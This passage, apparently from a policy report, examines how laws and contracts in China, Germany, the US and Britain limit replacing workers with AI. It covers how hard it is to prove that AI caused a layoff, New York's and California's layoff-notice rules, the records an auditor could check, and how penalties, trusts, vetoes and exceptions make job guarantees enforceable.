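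The rulings are also narrower than some headlines suggested. Digital Policy Alert's *China* notes that the Hangzhou court released its decision in a set of "typical cases", which guide other courts but don't bind them. Under Article 41 of the same law, a company may lay off 20 or more people, or a tenth of its workforce, because of major technological innovation. It must first try to change their contracts, consult the union or staff, and report its plan to the labour authorities. A company replacing 200 people could therefore have a better legal argument than one replacing a single worker such as Zhou.

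### What a German employer must do first

German law allows an employer to reorganise so that it needs fewer people, but requires several steps before it can dismiss anyone. For example, an insurer with 200 employees might want software to do the work of 30 claims clerks.

The insurer must tell the works council about the system while still planning it. Since 2021 the law has explicitly included AI in this duty and made it easier for the council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. If the software can monitor how individual clerks perform, as most claims software can, the insurer needs the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

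The insurer must then negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to cut the jobs. The council can't veto the cuts, but it can insist on a social plan, which usually provides severance pay and sometimes retraining. The conciliation board can impose such a plan. If the insurer dismissed the clerks without seriously trying to negotiate, it would owe each of them compensation, normally up to a year's pay. Dismissing 30 of its 200 employees would also require the insurer to notify the public employment agency.

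After that, each dismissal must satisfy the Protection Against Dismissal Act, which covers employees with more than six months' service at workplaces with more than ten staff. The insurer must show that the clerk's work has gone and that it has no suitable vacancy for her, even after reasonable retraining. It must choose among comparable clerks by length of service, age, dependants and disability. It must also consult the works council about each person, and a dismissal without that consultation is void.

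A clerk who sues within three weeks can win her job back. The court will consider only whether the decision to buy the software was plainly arbitrary and whether it really removed the need for her work, not whether it was wise. Many cases end in a settlement, often for about half a month's pay per year of service, or seven and a half months' pay for a clerk with 15 years' service.

Unlike an American clause against AI layoffs, German law requires the employer to prove that a dismissal is justified. If an insurer dismisses a claims clerk and exaggerates what its software can do, her lawyer can ask who is now handling the difficult claims. But if the software really does her work and no other job is free, the insurer can lawfully dismiss her. Volkswagen's negotiated ban on operational dismissals protects workers even in that situation.

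### American bills

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so a law against AI replacement would have to give American workers a protection that German and Chinese workers already have. Legislators have mostly chosen weaker measures. Three states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

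New York's proposed Workforce Stabilization Act would go further. It would require private companies to assess AI's effects before using it. Once the number of workers a corporation had displaced passed a fixed limit, it would also owe an extra 2% tax on its business income. This would make replacing workers more expensive but would not forbid it, and the bill had not become law when the Manhattan Institute described it in 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require public employers only to give notice before they start buying AI.

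American laws that reserve work for people tend to cover one occupation and are justified on grounds of safety or quality. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and barred community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in a course. These laws protect some jobs as well as patients and students. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

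The PRO Act, still a bill when the Economic Policy Institute backed it in November 2026, would make it easier to form a union. This could give more workers the chance to negotiate restrictions on replacing them with AI, though the Act would not directly restrict replacement itself.

A general right can achieve very little if no law sets out the details. Brazil's 1988 constitution promises workers protection from automation "in the form of the law", but more than three decades later Congress had not passed that law. Congress did ban self-service petrol pumps nationwide in 2000, and an inspector can see at a glance whether a station is complying.

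### Do legal limits protect more than they cost?

Economists object to dismissal laws mainly because employers also consider them when hiring. Suppose an insurer estimates a one-in-five chance that software will take over a new clerk's job within three years, and dismissing her would cost €30,000. The law adds €6,000 to the expected cost of hiring her. The insurer may hire fewer clerks, use temporary workers or buy the software sooner.

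Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, tested this in the United States, where state courts began allowing more lawsuits over wrongful dismissal in the 1970s. After the change, fewer people moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms started. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker and became less productive. The extra capital suggests that making workers harder to dismiss can encourage employers to use machines in place of new hires. But employment also grew strongly after states adopted the protections, which the theory doesn't predict, and the economists called their findings tentative.

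In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) found that the same kind of law increased innovation. They argue that employees take more risks on new ideas when their employer can't dismiss them in bad faith once the ideas succeed. A law could similarly make an insurer's promise believable to the clerks who teach its claims program.

These studies cover courts that let workers sue over unfair dismissals, and none of the laws they examine banned replacing workers with a particular technology. The studies are better evidence on German or Chinese rules than on New York's. The costs will probably rise as AI improves, because a ban that saves jobs will then make employers forgo larger savings.

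The objection to promising not to replace public service workers with AI is that people wait longer and pay more. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, that 84% of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work a year, about 0.2% of the work of a civil service of roughly half a million people. In a trial with 20,000 British civil servants, those given an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. A department could use that time to answer letters faster without dismissing anyone.

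New York's ban on displacement still allows an agency to let software handle routine applications if it moves the clerks to the backlog of difficult ones and keeps their pay the same. The separate ban on transferring duties could stop the agency from doing so, even if the clerks wanted the change. The critics have a much stronger case against this second ban than against the first. Unions still have a reason to want it, because it is easier to enforce.

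## How could anyone tell whether AI replaced a worker?

A worker who says AI took her job has to show that she would still have it if her employer had never bought the software. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, and the employer holds most of the evidence for estimating it.

### Why complete records may not settle the cause

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks. In one year it loses customers, so claims fall by 20%. It also installs a program that reduces the time a clerk spends on each claim by 25%. It now needs 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 clerks, so it lays off 40.

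If the number of claims had fallen without the program, the insurer would have needed 80 clerks, so the company can say that the program caused 20 of the layoffs. If the insurer had introduced the program without a fall in claims, it would have needed 75 clerks, so the union can say that the program caused 25. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the program saves less time when there are fewer claims to process. Neither shows which of the 40 laid-off clerks lost their jobs to the program.

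The wording of a causal clause can matter more than this difference. A California bill on layoff notices, SB 951, at first covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. Under that wording, the insurer could have argued that none of its 40 layoffs qualified. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that it was nearly impossible to establish AI as the whole cause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for legislators, that AI was unlikely ever to be the only cause of a layoff. The bill's author then broadened the test to "in whole or in substantial part". The program in the example would have a good chance of meeting the broader test, but the law doesn't say how large a substantial part is.

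The evidence is better if a company introduces an AI program in some offices before others. If the number of clerks falls by 18% in offices with the program and by 6% in those without it, the program may explain the 12-percentage-point difference. But the company could make the comparison misleading by starting with offices it already planned to shrink.

### Cutting jobs without an AI layoff

An employer can also avoid the question of whether AI caused layoffs by shrinking its workforce only as people leave. Suppose 10% of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year, and AI allows it to manage without replacing them. It will have 900 employees after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three, a reduction of 271 jobs with no layoffs.

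| Promise or rule | Result after three years |
|---|---|
| "No layoffs because of AI" | No breach |
| "No layoffs for any reason" | No breach |
| Job guarantee for the original 1,000 employees | No breach, if those who left did so voluntarily |
| "No jobs lost because of AI" | Arguable, because jobs disappeared but nobody was forced out of one |
| "At least 1,000 employees" | Breach in the first year |
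| "At least 700 employees" | No breach until the fourth year |
| "Every vacancy filled within 90 days" | Breach once the first vacancy passes 90 days |
| Layoff-notice laws | No notice required |

Reuters (2026) pointed out that California's layoff-notice law may miss changes that employers make through attrition, reduced hiring or restructuring, even if many jobs disappear. A hiring freeze can be hard to notice if it covers only one occupation. The insurer could stop recruiting junior clerks but hire enough salespeople to keep its total headcount the same.

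Outsourcing makes it harder to tell whether AI replaced a worker. If an insurer pays an outside firm to process its claims, and that firm uses AI, the insurer can truthfully say that it replaced its clerks with a supplier. Offshoring has a similar effect, because a clerk abroad may be cheaper both because her wages are lower and because AI helps her work faster, and the insurer's accounts may show only the combined saving.

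The insurer could also abolish the job of claims clerk, create a smaller number of "claims automation specialist" jobs and invite the clerks to apply. The two years' staff lists would show only that one occupation had disappeared and another had appeared. Someone would have to compare the actual duties of the two jobs to see how much of the old work remained.

Stricter performance ratings can turn a job cut into a series of dismissals for poor work, which don't count as layoffs. If managers used to rate 5% of clerks as unsatisfactory and the share rises to 15% after an AI program arrives, the standard has probably changed. Access to her personnel records could help a clerk challenge a sudden change in her own ratings, but she would also need her colleagues' ratings to show that the standard had changed. New York introduced rules on employees' access to these records on 8 November 2026, according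 to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026).

Finally, a company may cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't do their work. The California committee's analysis cites a report that the software company Oracle laid off 30,000 people to fund its AI infrastructure. These workers could reasonably say they lost their jobs because of AI. But a clause about AI replacing workers might not cover them. California's new notice rule might not either, because it requires the technology to be "replacing or automating employment positions".

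### What New York's employers reported

In March 2025 New York became the first American state to ask about automation on layoff notices (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). The form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology (National Law Review). Nearly a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. None gave AI as a reason (Government Technology, *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*).

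National figures suggest that this count is too low. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of the 1,170,821 job cuts they announced to AI, or 4.7%. The same share of New York's 28,300 workers would be about 1,300 people. A few large companies account for many of the AI cuts, so New York could have had far fewer by chance. Still, at least some of the 162 employers probably left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

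The Silicon Valley Leadership Group cited New York's result to argue that AI is rarely the sole cause of layoffs. But New York asks employers only whether technology contributed, and none said that it had. A test that also counts partial causes may therefore achieve little if employers apply it to themselves. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

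New York employers don't have to answer the state's question when they lay off fewer than 25 people, because layoffs that small don't require a notice. In July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A layoff of that size would not have required a notice.

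### When employers blame AI too readily

Employers seem much more willing to mention AI in public announcements, which the Challenger count is based on. One of the firm's counts in 2025 listed only 75 cuts under AI and about 20,000 under "technological updates". By the end of that year, the AI total had reached 54,836. AI can't have become hundreds of times better at replacing people within a few months. Some large companies announced cuts in that period, but employers had probably also begun to attribute cuts to AI that they would earlier have attributed to technological updates.

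The figures for 2026 are just as uneven. 中财网 reported 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. November had 20,992, more than 16 times as many as October. A few large announcements can cause such a jump. Blumenfeld reports that makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month for all reasons, the most since at least 2012, and that Ohio had more cuts than any other state. Much of both totals is probably due to Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio and plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. The November count may therefore include jobs that will disappear gradually, some through attrition.

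Employers can have good reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because investors may see a cut as a sign of progress if the company attributes it to AI and as a sign of trouble if it blames weak sales. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, cited in the California committee's analysis, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey doesn't show how many of the cuts had causes other than AI. Human Resources Director reports a useful test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast, which say a plan should name the work AI will change. If the insurer announces an "AI transformation" but can't say which tasks its clerks will stop doing, it may simply be cutting costs.

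A clause banning layoffs caused by AI would give employers a reason to stop exaggerating AI's role in job cuts. If the insurer had agreed to such a clause, the union could use the chief executive's boast to investors as evidence. The company's lawyers would presumably tell the chief executive to blame the economy instead. Public statements about AI are therefore likely to become less informative at the companies where workers most need to know why jobs were cut.

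### New disclosure laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 on 30 September 2026, and Giella reports that it will take effect in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose mass layoff meets the "substantial part" test will have to state how many jobs AI or other automation is eliminating, which tasks it will take over and what type of system is responsible. These details are more useful than a checkbox because workers can compare the listed tasks with what the software does. But the employer decides whether its layoff meets the test.

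The final law is also much narrower than earlier drafts. One version, in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators replaced this duty with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. They also left the thresholds unchanged, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes. The law applies when an employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has had 75 or more employees. The company that shrank from 1,000 to 729 would still not have to report anything.

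New York's proposed AI Labor Information Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2026) would cover that company. It applies to businesses in the state that are publicly traded or have more than 50 employees. Each year they would have to estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many had lost hours, and how many posts they had left unfilled "due in full or in part" to AI. If AI had played a part in every decision to leave a post unfilled, the company would have to include all 271 posts in its estimates over the three years.

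The legislature passed the bill in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that its sponsors were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) said bills from the session might remain undecided until the end of December. The bill penalises companies for failing to report but sets no separate penalty for an estimate that is too low. The public report would give combined figures by industry, region and company size, so a union probably couldn't use it to check a particular employer.

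The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still listed it as pending in early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The act would create the first national record of these layoffs, but it would depend on employers' own explanations, as New York's form does.

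### Records that could test an employer's explanation

Someone who wanted to check these explanations would need records that the employer creates in the ordinary course of business. Each has weaknesses.

| Record | Who holds it | How an employer could game it | Privacy or secrecy objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount and hours by job | Payroll and personnel departments | Rename jobs, or move people to part-time contracts | Could reveal individuals' pay and sick leave |
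| Vacancies left unfilled | Recruiters and department heads | Delete a post as soon as someone leaves, or advertise it and hire nobody | Could reveal plans to expand or close an office |
| Contractor spending | Finance department and contractors | Buy a finished service, so that no workers appear on the invoice | Could reveal prices to competitors |
| Software purchases | Purchasing and technology departments, and suppliers | Use AI features that come with existing software | Could reveal confidential contract terms or security weaknesses |
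| Logs of tasks done by AI agents | Employer or AI supplier | Delete logs early, or have a person click "approve" on every task | Could contain customers' data and details of how each employee works |

Headcount is the easiest record to check, and it is usually enough for an outcome clause. A causal clause requires several records together. Suppose the insurer's logs show that an AI agent settled 33,000 claims in a year, and clerks used to spend 20 minutes on each. Clerks would have needed 11,000 hours to settle those claims, which is about a year's work for seven people at 1,600 hours each. If the insurer lays off 20 clerks and says AI has taken over their work, it needs another explanation for 13 of them. If it lays off seven and blames weak sales, the union has reason to doubt that explanation.

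This estimate could be too high. The agent probably handles the easiest claims, which may have taken a clerk only ten minutes each, and clerks may spend hours correcting its mistakes. The estimate could also be too low if the agent drafts letters or gathers documents for claims that a clerk then finishes. The log would need to record partly completed tasks and corrections as well as finished claims.

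The verifier also needs to know how long the work took before the company introduced the agent. A company that starts keeping records only at launch has no earlier figures to compare. Workers and managers could time a sample of claims beforehand, but both sides would have an interest in the result. For instance, clerks might work slowly if they expected the figures to protect their jobs.

Purchase records may not show that the insurer uses AI, because its software supplier could add an AI agent in a routine update without the insurer ordering one. A list of the systems in use and the tasks each performs, similar to the inventory Kaiser's unions asked for, would be more helpful.

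Workers may object to detailed logs. A record of how often a clerk corrects the agent could help her union prove that the insurer still needs her, but managers could also use it to rank her against her colleagues. The insurer might also use her corrections to train the agent's successor. Monthly totals for each type of task would avoid most of these problems and be enough for the calculation above, but someone would still need access to the logs to check the totals.

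### A union, an auditor or a regulator

Unions know the work well and can often tell when an employer's explanation for a layoff is false. In the United States, an employer must give a union the information it needs to decide whether to pursue a grievance. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), after union members saw machinery leaving their plant. The union didn't have to prove first that the company had broken the contract. A union that suspects that AI replaced workers could ask for staffing figures and a list of the tasks the software performs, if these are relevant to a promise in its contract.

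This right has limits. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted an employer's refusal to give a union employees' aptitude-test scores without the employees' consent. An employer could make a similar argument about performance ratings or logs that identify individual clerks. It may also worry that the union will use commercial information in the next pay talks. Workers without a union have nobody to make the request.

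An outside auditor can inspect confidential records and tell the two sides only what they need to know. The East Coast dockworkers' contract already lets the union ask for an independent technology audit. An auditor can easily check whether a terminal has installed a banned crane or whether a company's headcount has dropped below a minimum. To decide whether AI caused a layoff, the auditor has to choose a method, and the example of the 40 clerks shows that two reasonable methods can give different answers. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the method in advance. They should also choose the auditor jointly, because an auditor hired by the employer alone may hesitate to upset a client.

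A regulator can cover workers who have no union and can demand records that an employer refuses to give an auditor. California's layoff-notice law already lets the state's Labor Commissioner examine an employer's books during an investigation. But a regulator can generally enforce only the law, so it would have no reason to investigate if the insurer broke a voluntary promise that no statute covered.

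Regulators also need money and staff. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the department receiving the notices $1.8 million initially and at least $400,000 a year. Inspecting payroll records and software logs at hundreds of companies would presumably cost much more. A cheaper first step would be to compare employers' notices with what they tell investors. If a company leaves the box on New York's notice empty in the same month that its chief executive credits AI with reducing the workforce, the state has good reason to ask for the company's records.

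## Which terms make a commitment hard to break?

An employer that loses an arbitration over AI still profits from breaking its promise if the award is smaller than its savings on wages. A promise is therefore hard to break only if its terms make a breach cost more than it saves, or let somebody stop the breach before it happens.

### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier condition for keeping a promise treated the promise as permanent. If a guarantee has only *T* years left, a breach today is worth, for each job,

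(*s* − *b*) × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*)/*r*.

With a yearly saving (*s*) of $40,000, lost cooperation (*b*) of $8,000, a discount rate (*r*) of 10% and five years left, the penalty has to be larger than $32,000 × 3.79, or about $121,000.

| Years left | Gain per job if AI saves $40,000 a year | Gain per job if AI saves $60,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $121,000 | $197,000 |
| 3 | $80,000 | $129,000 |
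| 1 | $29,000 | $47,000 |
| No end date | $320,000 | $520,000 |

The penalty can shrink as the end date approaches, because an employer with one year left loses little by waiting. But if AI improves, a schedule agreed in advance may reduce the penalty too fast. If the saving from replacing a worker rose to $100,000 with two years left, the employer would gain $160,000 per job by breaking the commitment, while a schedule based on a $40,000 saving would have cut the penalty to $56,000. The employer could instead agree to pay each worker full wages and benefits until the guarantee ends, whether or not she works. Replacing her would then save nothing on wages, however cheap the software became.

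These sums assume that the employer always gets caught and pays promptly. If it had a 50% chance of not being caught, they would double. If the employer expects to pay 15 months later, about as long as the Politico arbitration took, the $121,000 becomes $137,000.

A closed-group guarantee, which covers only staff employed when it starts, needs less money behind it than an open one, which obliges the employer to fill every vacancy. Take an insurer with 100 clerks, 10% of whom leave each year. Under a closed-group guarantee, the insurer can use software to replace anyone who leaves, so it gains from dismissing a clerk only for the years she would otherwise have stayed. That gain averages about $101,000 per clerk, or $10.1 million for the group. An open guarantee would need $12.1 million. After three years, the closed group would be down to 73 people and need $3.9 million, while the open guarantee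 would still need $5.6 million.

### Severance and money in trust

The simplest term is a fixed payment for each job the employer cuts. Unlike Volkswagen's single payment of €1 billion, the total rises with the number of people dismissed, and the employer pays nothing until it dismisses someone. But most severance pay, like that in the Las Vegas casino contracts, is too small to deter an employer from cutting jobs.

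A very large payment may be unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum payable on breach if it is far out of proportion to the loss it is supposed to cover. A clerk on $50,000 who finds similar work after six months has lost $25,000 in pay, so the insurer's lawyers could argue that $121,000 is an unlawful penalty. The risk is smaller if the contract lets the insurer lay workers off provided it pays the severance, because a layoff with severance is then not a breach.

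The employer may also have no money left when the payment falls due. To guard against this, it can hand the money to an independent trustee at the start. The trustee pays any clerk the employer lays off and returns the rest to the employer in stages as the guarantee runs down. If the employer could otherwise earn 10% on its money and the trust earns 4%, tying it up costs about $23,000 per job over five years. A bank guarantee would give similar protection for a fee, without tying up all the cash.

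A fund that compensates workers gives their employer little reason to keep them unless it refunds unspent money to the employer. The West Coast dock employers' 1960 trust fund paid its unspent guarantee money to the workers, so employers got none of it back by avoiding layoffs. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, which would also give employers little reason to keep workers. It might leave displaced workers much better off, but it would help them only after they had lost their jobs.

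### Delays, vetoes and votes

Financial terms make it more expensive for an employer to break a commitment. Other terms let a third party block the breach, and their value depends heavily on how soon that party acts. Delta Air Lines had promised its pilots protection from furloughs, which are layoffs with a right to return, but it began furloughing them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their union filed a grievance that it expected an arbitrator to hear within 90 days, according to CNN Money's *Delta pilots fight job cuts* (2001). In early 2003 an arbitrator partly upheld the union's case and ordered Delta to stop the furloughs. Breaking Travel News' *Delta Pilots Pleased with Arbitrator's Decision* reported that the ruling saved 20 pilots from a furlough planned for March, but 1,060 were already on furlough.

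A contract can bar an employer from replacing workers until an arbitrator has ruled on the dispute. American courts order an employer to wait only in limited circumstances, so the parties need to write this freeze into the contract. A freeze can be expensive. If replacing 100 clerks would gain an insurer $3.2 million a year, a 15-month freeze would cost it $4 million, and a union with a weak case could use the delay to extract concessions. Limiting the freeze to 60 days would cut the cost to about $530,000, but would require an arbitrator who can decide that quickly.

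A union veto has no such limit, but the union may sell it for anything up to the whole gain from the software. A sale can be good for the workers, but those who keep their jobs may outvote those who lose them. The employer may also try to avoid the veto by moving the work to a supplier.

American Airlines needed its pilots' union's consent before it made new deals to sell seats on other domestic airlines' flights (codesharing). If the union refused, an arbitrator decided, and had to follow the standard set by five rival airlines' contracts, according to a bankruptcy ruling, *In re AMR Corp* (Lane, 2012). A similar clause on AI would let an insurer automate only as much as its unionised rivals could, so it would protect nobody if those rivals had no limits.

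Seats on the board let workers see an employer's plans early, but seldom let them stop those plans. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who usually represents shareholders, can break a tie. Volkswagen's workers blocked a plan in July 2026 because the state of Lower Saxony, a shareholder, voted with them. An insurer that gave its clerks two of its ten board seats would lose little freedom, but would find it harder to hide a plan to replace them. Even then, confidentiality rules may stop those two directors from telling their colleagues.

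Workers who own their company would still need a guarantee to protect them from one another, because they all receive the profits from AI but don't all face the same risk of being replaced. For example, 100 clerks might own their insurer equally, and software could replace 20 of them for a net gain of $640,000 a year. If the 20 have to sell their shares when they leave, the other 80 each gain $8,000 a year, and they can outvote the 20 by four to one. If the 20 keep their shares, everyone gets $6,400 a year, which is poor compensation for a lost job.

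### Binding a buyer or a supplier

A new owner may not feel bound, or be legally bound, by the old owner's promises. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets rather than its shares can generally decline to take on its union contract. Unions therefore ask for a clause that forbids the employer from selling unless the buyer accepts the contract. This clause usually lowers the sale price, because a buyer will offer less if it can't cut staff.

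In Britain, the buyer of a company can make its own binding promise. In 2010 the Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for listed companies, publicly criticised the American food company Kraft for saying, during its bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury, that it believed it could keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory open. The Panel accepted that the belief was honest but found it had no reasonable basis, because Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's own plan to close the factory (*UK: Rule 19.1 of the Takeover Code and public criticism for Kraft*, 2010). In 2014 the drug company Pfizer described a vague commitment to Britain as legally binding while it was bidding for its British rival AstraZeneca. Its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that jobs might be cut, Fortune (2016) reported.

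Since January 2015, bidders in UK takeovers have had to choose between a statement of intention and a post-offer undertaking. Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Takeover Code* (2016) explains that a statement of intention must be accurate and reasonable when made, but nobody can force the bidder to follow it. A post-offer undertaking binds the bidder for a stated period. The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) requires the bidder to report regularly in writing, and lets the Panel insist on an independent supervisor and go to court. The Panel wanted early warning because a court can stop a company from closing a factory much more easily than it can make the company reopen one.

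SoftBank, a Japanese investor, gave the first such undertaking in 2016 when it bought Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge. It promised to at least double Arm's British workforce within five years, to at least 3,498 people by autumn 2021, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*. Conventus Law (2016) reported that the undertaking had no conditions and that the accountants Grant Thornton supervised it.

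SoftBank kept its word. Arm's British workforce grew from 1,770 to about 3,500, according to Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest*. In 2022, after the undertaking expired, Arm cut 700 of those jobs. The Daily Telegraph's *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal* quotes Arm sources saying that most were administrative. The undertaking had required most of the new recruits to be technical staff.

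Arm still had about 1,000 more British employees than in 2016. Either the promise had some lasting effect or SoftBank would have hired many of them anyway. The case shows that a large company will meet a precise headcount target that an outsider checks. It is weaker evidence on AI, because SoftBank was expanding a business that needed engineers, not keeping people whose work a machine could do. Under the rules, a promise made by Arm alone would not have bound SoftBank unless SoftBank had adopted it.

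Governments can bind their suppliers by writing job conditions into public contracts. A state that pays the insurer to process medical claims could require a minimum number of clerks and withhold payment if the insurer employed fewer. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost because suppliers would bid higher. The threat of losing payment can deter a supplier only if the contract is worth more to it than replacing the workers. If the state's business earns the insurer $2 million a year, and the insurer could gain $3.2 million a year by replacing 100 clerks who mostly serve other customers, it would do better to give up the contract. Officials may also hesitate to punish a supplier they cannot quickly replace.

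### When the employer may be excused

A promise with no exceptions can push a company in a crisis towards bankruptcy, where the whole contract may be lost. But an exception can easily be broad enough to excuse any breach. The Takeover Panel refuses conditions that refer to a "material change of circumstances", to directors' duties or to unspecified events of *force majeure* (extraordinary events outside a party's control). Many of those it consulted wanted a *force majeure* exception, so the Panel compromised. It excuses a bidder if it agrees that an outside event has made the promise impossible to keep, not just harder. Under that test, a rival's cheaper AI would not excuse an insurer from a promise to keep its clerks, because keeping them would be more expensive but not impossible.

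Delta's contract had a looser exception, which allowed furloughs in extraordinary circumstances beyond the company's control. The airline cited the attacks and the fall in bookings that followed. The arbitrator found that by 2003 the weak economy, not the attacks, was the main cause of further furloughs. He also said that Delta had to begin recalling pilots as its traffic returned to earlier levels, according to FlightGlobal. The promise was an outcome clause, but its exception depended on what caused the furloughs, so the two sides still argued about causes.

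A financial trigger avoids some of this. The table compares a trigger based on an audited yearly loss, one based on a 25% fall in sales, and one that leaves the decision to management.

| What happens at the insurer | Audited loss | Sales down 25% | Management's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recession cuts sales by 30% and causes a loss | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Sales and profits hold up, but AI could do the clerks' work | Not excused | Not excused | Excused if managers say the business needs it |
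| Heavy spending on AI causes a loss | Excused | Not excused | Excused |
| AI cuts costs, and the insurer lowers its prices by 30% but keeps its customers and profits | Not excused | Excused | Excused |
| A rival takes a tenth of its customers and a small loss follows | Excused | Not excused | Excused |

The third and fourth rows are the dangerous ones, because the insurer's own decisions would release it from its promise. The Panel normally bars a company from relying on an exception it brought about itself, and a labour contract could include the same rule. The contract could also require both a loss and a fall in sales before it releases the company, and exclude AI spending and restructuring costs when calculating the loss. But accounts take months to audit, and a company running out of cash can't wait that long. Cutting hours, as Lincoln Electric and Volkswagen did, would help it get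 through those months without layoffs.

Vague wording can be worse for workers than an exception that is generous to the employer. Pacific Bell's policy was supposed to end if business conditions changed in a certain way, but the California Supreme Court majority thought nobody could reasonably measure that change. It therefore treated the policy as having no fixed duration, which let the company end it. A condition such as "two consecutive years of audited losses" might have bound Pacific Bell until it had those losses.

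### What courts will enforce without a union

American employers generally need no reason to dismiss a worker, but an explicit contract overrides that rule, according to *Job Security for the At Will Employee*. To enforce an employer's promise, a worker without a union therefore has to show that it became part of her contract. A ruling published by the Illinois Courts sets out that state's test for employee handbooks. The promise must be clear enough for an employee to take it as an offer, and she must start or continue work after learning of it. "AI will support our staff" would probably fail this test because it doesn't clearly offer anybody a job.

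An employer may be able to withdraw even an enforceable handbook promise. In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital*, four nurses relied on a 1971 handbook policy on layoffs for economic reasons. The hospital added a disclaimer in 1983 and dismissed them in 1991. *Here's a Disclaimer about Employee Manuals* reports that the court ruled for the nurses because the hospital had given them nothing in return for the rights it took away. In California, continuing to work would have counted as accepting the change. Pedersen finds that courts siding with employers tend to focus on what the employer meant by a disclaimer, while those siding with workers focus on what the handbook led employees to expect.

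An employer can remove most of this doubt by leaving out the disclaimer, naming an end date and having each worker sign. It may still pay workers later to give up their claims. Of the 60 Pacific Bell managers who sued, 52 had signed away their claims, and the courts dismissed their cases.

In Britain and the United States, directors' duties generally allow them to commit a company to a long contract if they honestly judge that it will benefit the company, and a later board can't cancel the contract just because it has become expensive. The duties matter more when the board first makes the promise. Directors who tied up $12 million without getting anything in return might face complaints from shareholders, so they would be wise to record what the company gains, such as the clerks' help in training the software.

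### What a bankruptcy court can undo

An American company reorganising under Chapter 11 can ask a judge to let it reject its union contracts under section 1113 of the bankruptcy code (*Rejection of collective bargaining agreements*). As Lane explains, the company must first propose changes that are necessary for its reorganisation and fair to everyone affected, share the relevant information and negotiate in good faith. The judge may approve rejection only if the union refused the proposal without good cause and the balance of interests clearly favours rejection. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois said in 2025 that these standards are stricter than those for ordinary contracts. But in 2014 the same court let a company that had already closed reject its union contracts under section 1113, according to *Illinois Bankruptcy Court Lets Employer Reject Its Collective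 Bargaining Agreements*.

American Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2011, after losing more than $10 billion in ten years. Its pilots' contract protected pilots above a certain place on the seniority list from furlough, and the airline asked the bankruptcy court to remove all limits on furloughs. Judge Sean Lane refused on 15 August 2012. The airline's business plan called for 400 furloughs, and the contract already allowed 2,000. The contract also had an exception for emergencies, which the airline had used to furlough 2,900 pilots after the 2001 attacks. Removing the limits might have saved as little as $300,000 a year, while the airline wanted $370 million a year in savings from its pilots.

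Two days after the ruling, American tried again to reject the pilots' contract, having dropped its furlough demand and narrowed its request on codesharing, according to JD Supra's *Court Denies American Airlines’ Motion to Reject CBAs*. Lane allowed the rejection on 4 September, Mondaq (2012) reported.

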